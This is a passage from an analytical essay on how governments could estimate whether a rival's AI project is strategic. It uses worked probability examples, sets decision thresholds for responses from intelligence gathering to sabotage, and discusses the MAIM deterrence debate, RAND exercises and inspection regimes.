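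Easy forgery also weakens genuine evidence. Suppose genuine plans leak from 5% of strategic projects in a given year, and forged plans appear for 1% of all projects. An analyst will then see what looks like a leaked plan for about 6% of strategic projects and 1% of commercial ones, a ratio of 6. If forgeries become five times as common, the shares are about 10% and 5%, and the ratio falls to 2. If 2% of all projects are strategic, seeing such a plan would then raise the probability that a project is strategic to only 4%, instead of 11%.

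Mulligan expects this to make human sources more valuable. In one example, a country hides its important phone calls among ten times as many AI-made fakes. An eavesdropper can hear the calls but can't tell which are genuine, while an agent inside might know which are genuine but not what was said. With 100 genuine calls and 1,000 fakes, only 9% of the calls the eavesdropper collects are genuine. If the agent recognises 90 of the genuine calls and mistakes 50 fakes for real ones, 64% of the calls the agent picks out are genuine.

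The article also argues that good satellite images and the software to interpret them are becoming available to everyone, so they give any one country less of an advantage. Leaders' intentions and the contents of isolated computers, which both bear directly on whether a project is strategic, will remain hard to obtain without a human source. AI developers may also be unusually open to being approached as sources, because many have doubts about their own work.

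Human sources will be more valuable but also harder to recruit and check. Mulligan says cameras and pattern recognition will expose meetings that an officer could once have kept secret. Mulligan also says most people who volunteer secrets are fabricators, enemy plants or otherwise useless. One AI system told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. If five in a hundred volunteers were genuine, a test with that accuracy would pass about five genuine volunteers and two false ones. At 80% accuracy, which may be closer to what an embassy could achieve, it would pass four genuine volunteers and nineteen false ones.

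Even a genuine source may not know what a project is for, as the case of Biopreparat showed.

### How much certainty an action needs

What a government should do depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probability of strategic intent. Call that probability *p*. Acting against the project has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

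*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a strategic project is as bad as acting against a commercial one, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the project is strategic. If missing a strategic project is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. The project with five independent warning signs exceeds both thresholds. With the shared customer, its probability is 24.6%, just below the lower threshold.

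Each possible response has its own bar, because the costs of error differ. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if a rival's strategic project succeeded, sabotage has an even chance of preventing that, and retaliation would take away 30 units whether the project was strategic or commercial. Sabotaging a strategic project then gains 20 units on average (half of 100, minus 30). Sabotaging a commercial one loses 40, if lost trade and damage to the government's reputation add 10 to the loss from retaliation. The cost of a false negative is the 20 units the government would have gained, and the cost of a false positive is the 40 it would lose, so the bar is 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or 67%. The other rows of the table use equally rough invented figures.

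| Response | Loss if the project is commercial | Gain if it is strategic | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| More satellite images and open-source research | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Recruiting a source inside | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Trade restrictions | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Covert sabotage | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Missile strikes | 400 | 20 | 95% |

Collecting more information requires little confidence because a wasted search does little harm, while a useful one leaves time to respond. If the estimated probability that a project is strategic is 25%, the government should recruit a source and leave the site alone. At 75%, it would sabotage the site. Overlooking one shared customer could raise the estimate enough to make the government attack a business.

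The case for sabotage also depends heavily on how likely it is to work. If the chance of success is 30% instead of 50%, the expected benefit only equals the harm from retaliation, and even certainty about the project's intent wouldn't justify an attack.

The 100-unit loss also rests on the assumption that a strategic project left alone would win a lasting lead. Most strategic projects might produce only a better targeting system. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. If only one strategic project in ten would inflict the full 100-unit loss on rivals and the rest would inflict none, the expected loss is 10 units, and a sabotage campaign that risked 30 in retaliation would make no sense.

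More information can be worth having even when the evidence already justifies sabotage. If a project is 75% likely to be strategic, sabotaging it at once has an expected gain of 5 units, from a 75% chance of gaining 20 and a 25% chance of losing 40. A government that could learn the truth first would sabotage the project only if it was strategic, which would raise the expected gain to 15 units. Learning the truth is therefore worth up to 10 units, provided the project can't finish in the meantime.

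### Whether rivals can see enough for deterrence

MAIM requires governments to make this judgement about each other, and Arnold thinks they would often get it wrong. He argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for any monitoring to track, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also raise tensions, because a state that steals secrets to measure a rival's progress could use them to catch up.

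In his example of a false positive, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and Washington concludes that China is surging ahead. In his example of a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model design. He fears that each side will feel pressure to strike early because it expects the other to do the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from the race itself. Even without MAIM, frightened states would spy on and attack each other, and states with weak AI programmes might even prefer outright war to falling behind. MAIM would add an agreed ladder of responses, talks about where the limits lie, and inspections. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke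 a nuclear response, and they see no sign that any rival wants to test that threshold.

Part of this disagreement comes from two uses of the word MAIM, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates. MAIM can be a forecast that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or a recommendation that they make this deterrence regime stronger and more stable. If the forecast is right, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that better observation would help, because governments will act on what they think they see anyway. Arnold's objection is stronger against the recommendation, because a declared threat of sabotage gives every owner another reason to hide. The threat's effect on openness probably depends on what owners get for opening up. Commercial owners would have a reason to accept inspectors if inspected sites were reliably spared from sabotage.

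RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the forecast with a simple model. It treats a single round of the US-China race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both sides end up sabotaging, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating such a game normally makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. A state that expected its rival to win a lasting lead would be less confident that there would be a next round.

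Other researchers at RAND think the threat isn't believable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM soon after its publication in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. The three critics expected each side to study the other with growing paranoia, ending in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the decision rule's terms, they think sabotage on the scale required has a low chance of success and a very high cost, and that analysts could seldom establish a high enough probability.

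Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather as much intelligence as they can, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Resilience reduces the harm from a missed strategic project. If it cut the loss in the earlier example from 100 units to 60, the expected benefit of sabotage would fall to 30 units, equal to the loss from retaliation, so sabotage would bring no net gain.

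Resilience would make the analyst's work harder, though. Mazarr's measures include hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which a rival could mistake for preparing to seek dominance. He accepts this risk partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single mistake would be decisive. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes that assumption less safe but doesn't refute it.

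### When the programme is known and the motive is not

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that tested what people would do if intelligence agencies answered much of the question for them. Participants advising an imaginary president first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have crossed the AGI threshold and wanted direct government support.

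They still disagreed about what to do. Those who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Both groups had to judge whether the technical claims were true. The Chinese deadline implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the American company had an obvious interest in being believed.

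Analysts could have tested part of the Chinese report. At Epoch AI's prices, $200 billion would build about 5,300 megawatts of data centres, more than six times the power of Abilene's computing equipment. The sum is also about four and a half times what ByteDance alone planned to invest in 2026. A programme of that size with a 12-month deadline would have to start buying or commandeering chips almost at once. If no such orders or transfers appeared within a few months, the plan would probably be a bluff, a forgery or an unfunded ambition. If they did appear, analysts would know the programme was real, but purchases by commercial companies might look the same.

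China's actual motives are less clear than those in the exercise. Stokes considers four interpretations of them and concludes that China's approach to AGI is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. A year earlier, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) went further, arguing that American companies were racing for AGI while China pursued long-term development.

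Other American analysts are more alarmed. *Red Lines* (2026), which CNAS published two months before Stokes's study, says that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* cites a 2026 American threat assessment that describes a coordinated Chinese national strategy to overtake the United States in AI influence by 2030. It also quotes Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, who points out that China has unreleased models and that its real gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

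These accounts can be reconciled, because a government can want national leadership in AI while most of its companies want customers. National policy is also the same for every project in the country, so an analyst can't use it to tell which projects are strategic and should count it only once, in the base rate. Counting it again each time a Chinese company comes under review would make the whole industry look strategic.

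The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reports that Stokes nevertheless wants Washington to consider espionage, cyber operations and strikes. He has said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This fits his finding of mixed motives, since planning an attack requires much less evidence than carrying it out. Agencies that set their standard of proof before a crisis are also less likely to lower it out of fear.

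### Declarations, inspections and refusals

A declaration would list a country's large AI sites, with each site's owner, power supply, main users and rough division of work between research and customers. Making one takes little effort, so it is weak evidence by itself, but analysts could check it by comparing the declared power with satellite estimates and asking the named customers whether they use the site. Leaving a large site off the list would also be suspicious, which it isn't today because nobody has to declare anything.

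Inspectors could look for the strong indicators that outsiders rarely see, such as military data in the main model or officials who control the results. Suppose an inspection would find one of these at 80% of strategic sites and wrongly report one at 5% of commercial sites. If the project with the shared customer starts with a 25% probability of being strategic, a positive report raises that to 84% and a negative one lowers it to 6%. One visit could therefore change the decision in either direction, since 84% is above the 67% bar for covert sabotage and 6% is below the 9% bar for recruiting a source.

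Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and consider early work on such methods promising. Inspectors still couldn't know what an owner would decide later, such as fine-tuning a civilian model for the army, so they would need to date their findings and inspect again.

Commercial owners also fear theft and attack, so refusing an inspection is weak evidence that a project is strategic. If 90% of strategic owners and 70% of commercial ones would turn away inspectors who could read their code, a refusal is only 1.3 times as likely from a strategic owner, and it raises a 25% probability that the project is strategic to 30%. A less intrusive request, such as the power meter suggested earlier, is a better test. Suppose that 70% of strategic owners but only 20% of commercial ones would refuse a meter that rivals had offered to accept at their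 own sites. A refusal is then 3.5 times as likely from a strategic owner and raises the probability from 25% to 54%, while acceptance lowers it to 11%. By the earlier table, 54% would justify trade restrictions but not sabotage.

The weight of a refusal also depends on who made the decision. If a government forbids all its companies to accept inspectors, the refusal is evidence about the government, not about any particular company. Hardening and refusal, which Hendrycks and Khoja combine, also often share a cause, since an owner that expects an attack may both harden its site and keep inspectors out. If hardening has a ratio of 2 and refusal a ratio of 3.5, their combined ratio may be little more than 3.5, and multiplying them to get 7 would be the same mistake as with the government customer.

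A refusal would be more informative if the request were routine. A government that first asks to inspect a site after threatening it will learn mostly that the owner is afraid. According to Stokes, the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI. The two governments could use this channel to agree on a short declaration and a few simple checks for every site above a certain size, before either has a particular site in mind.
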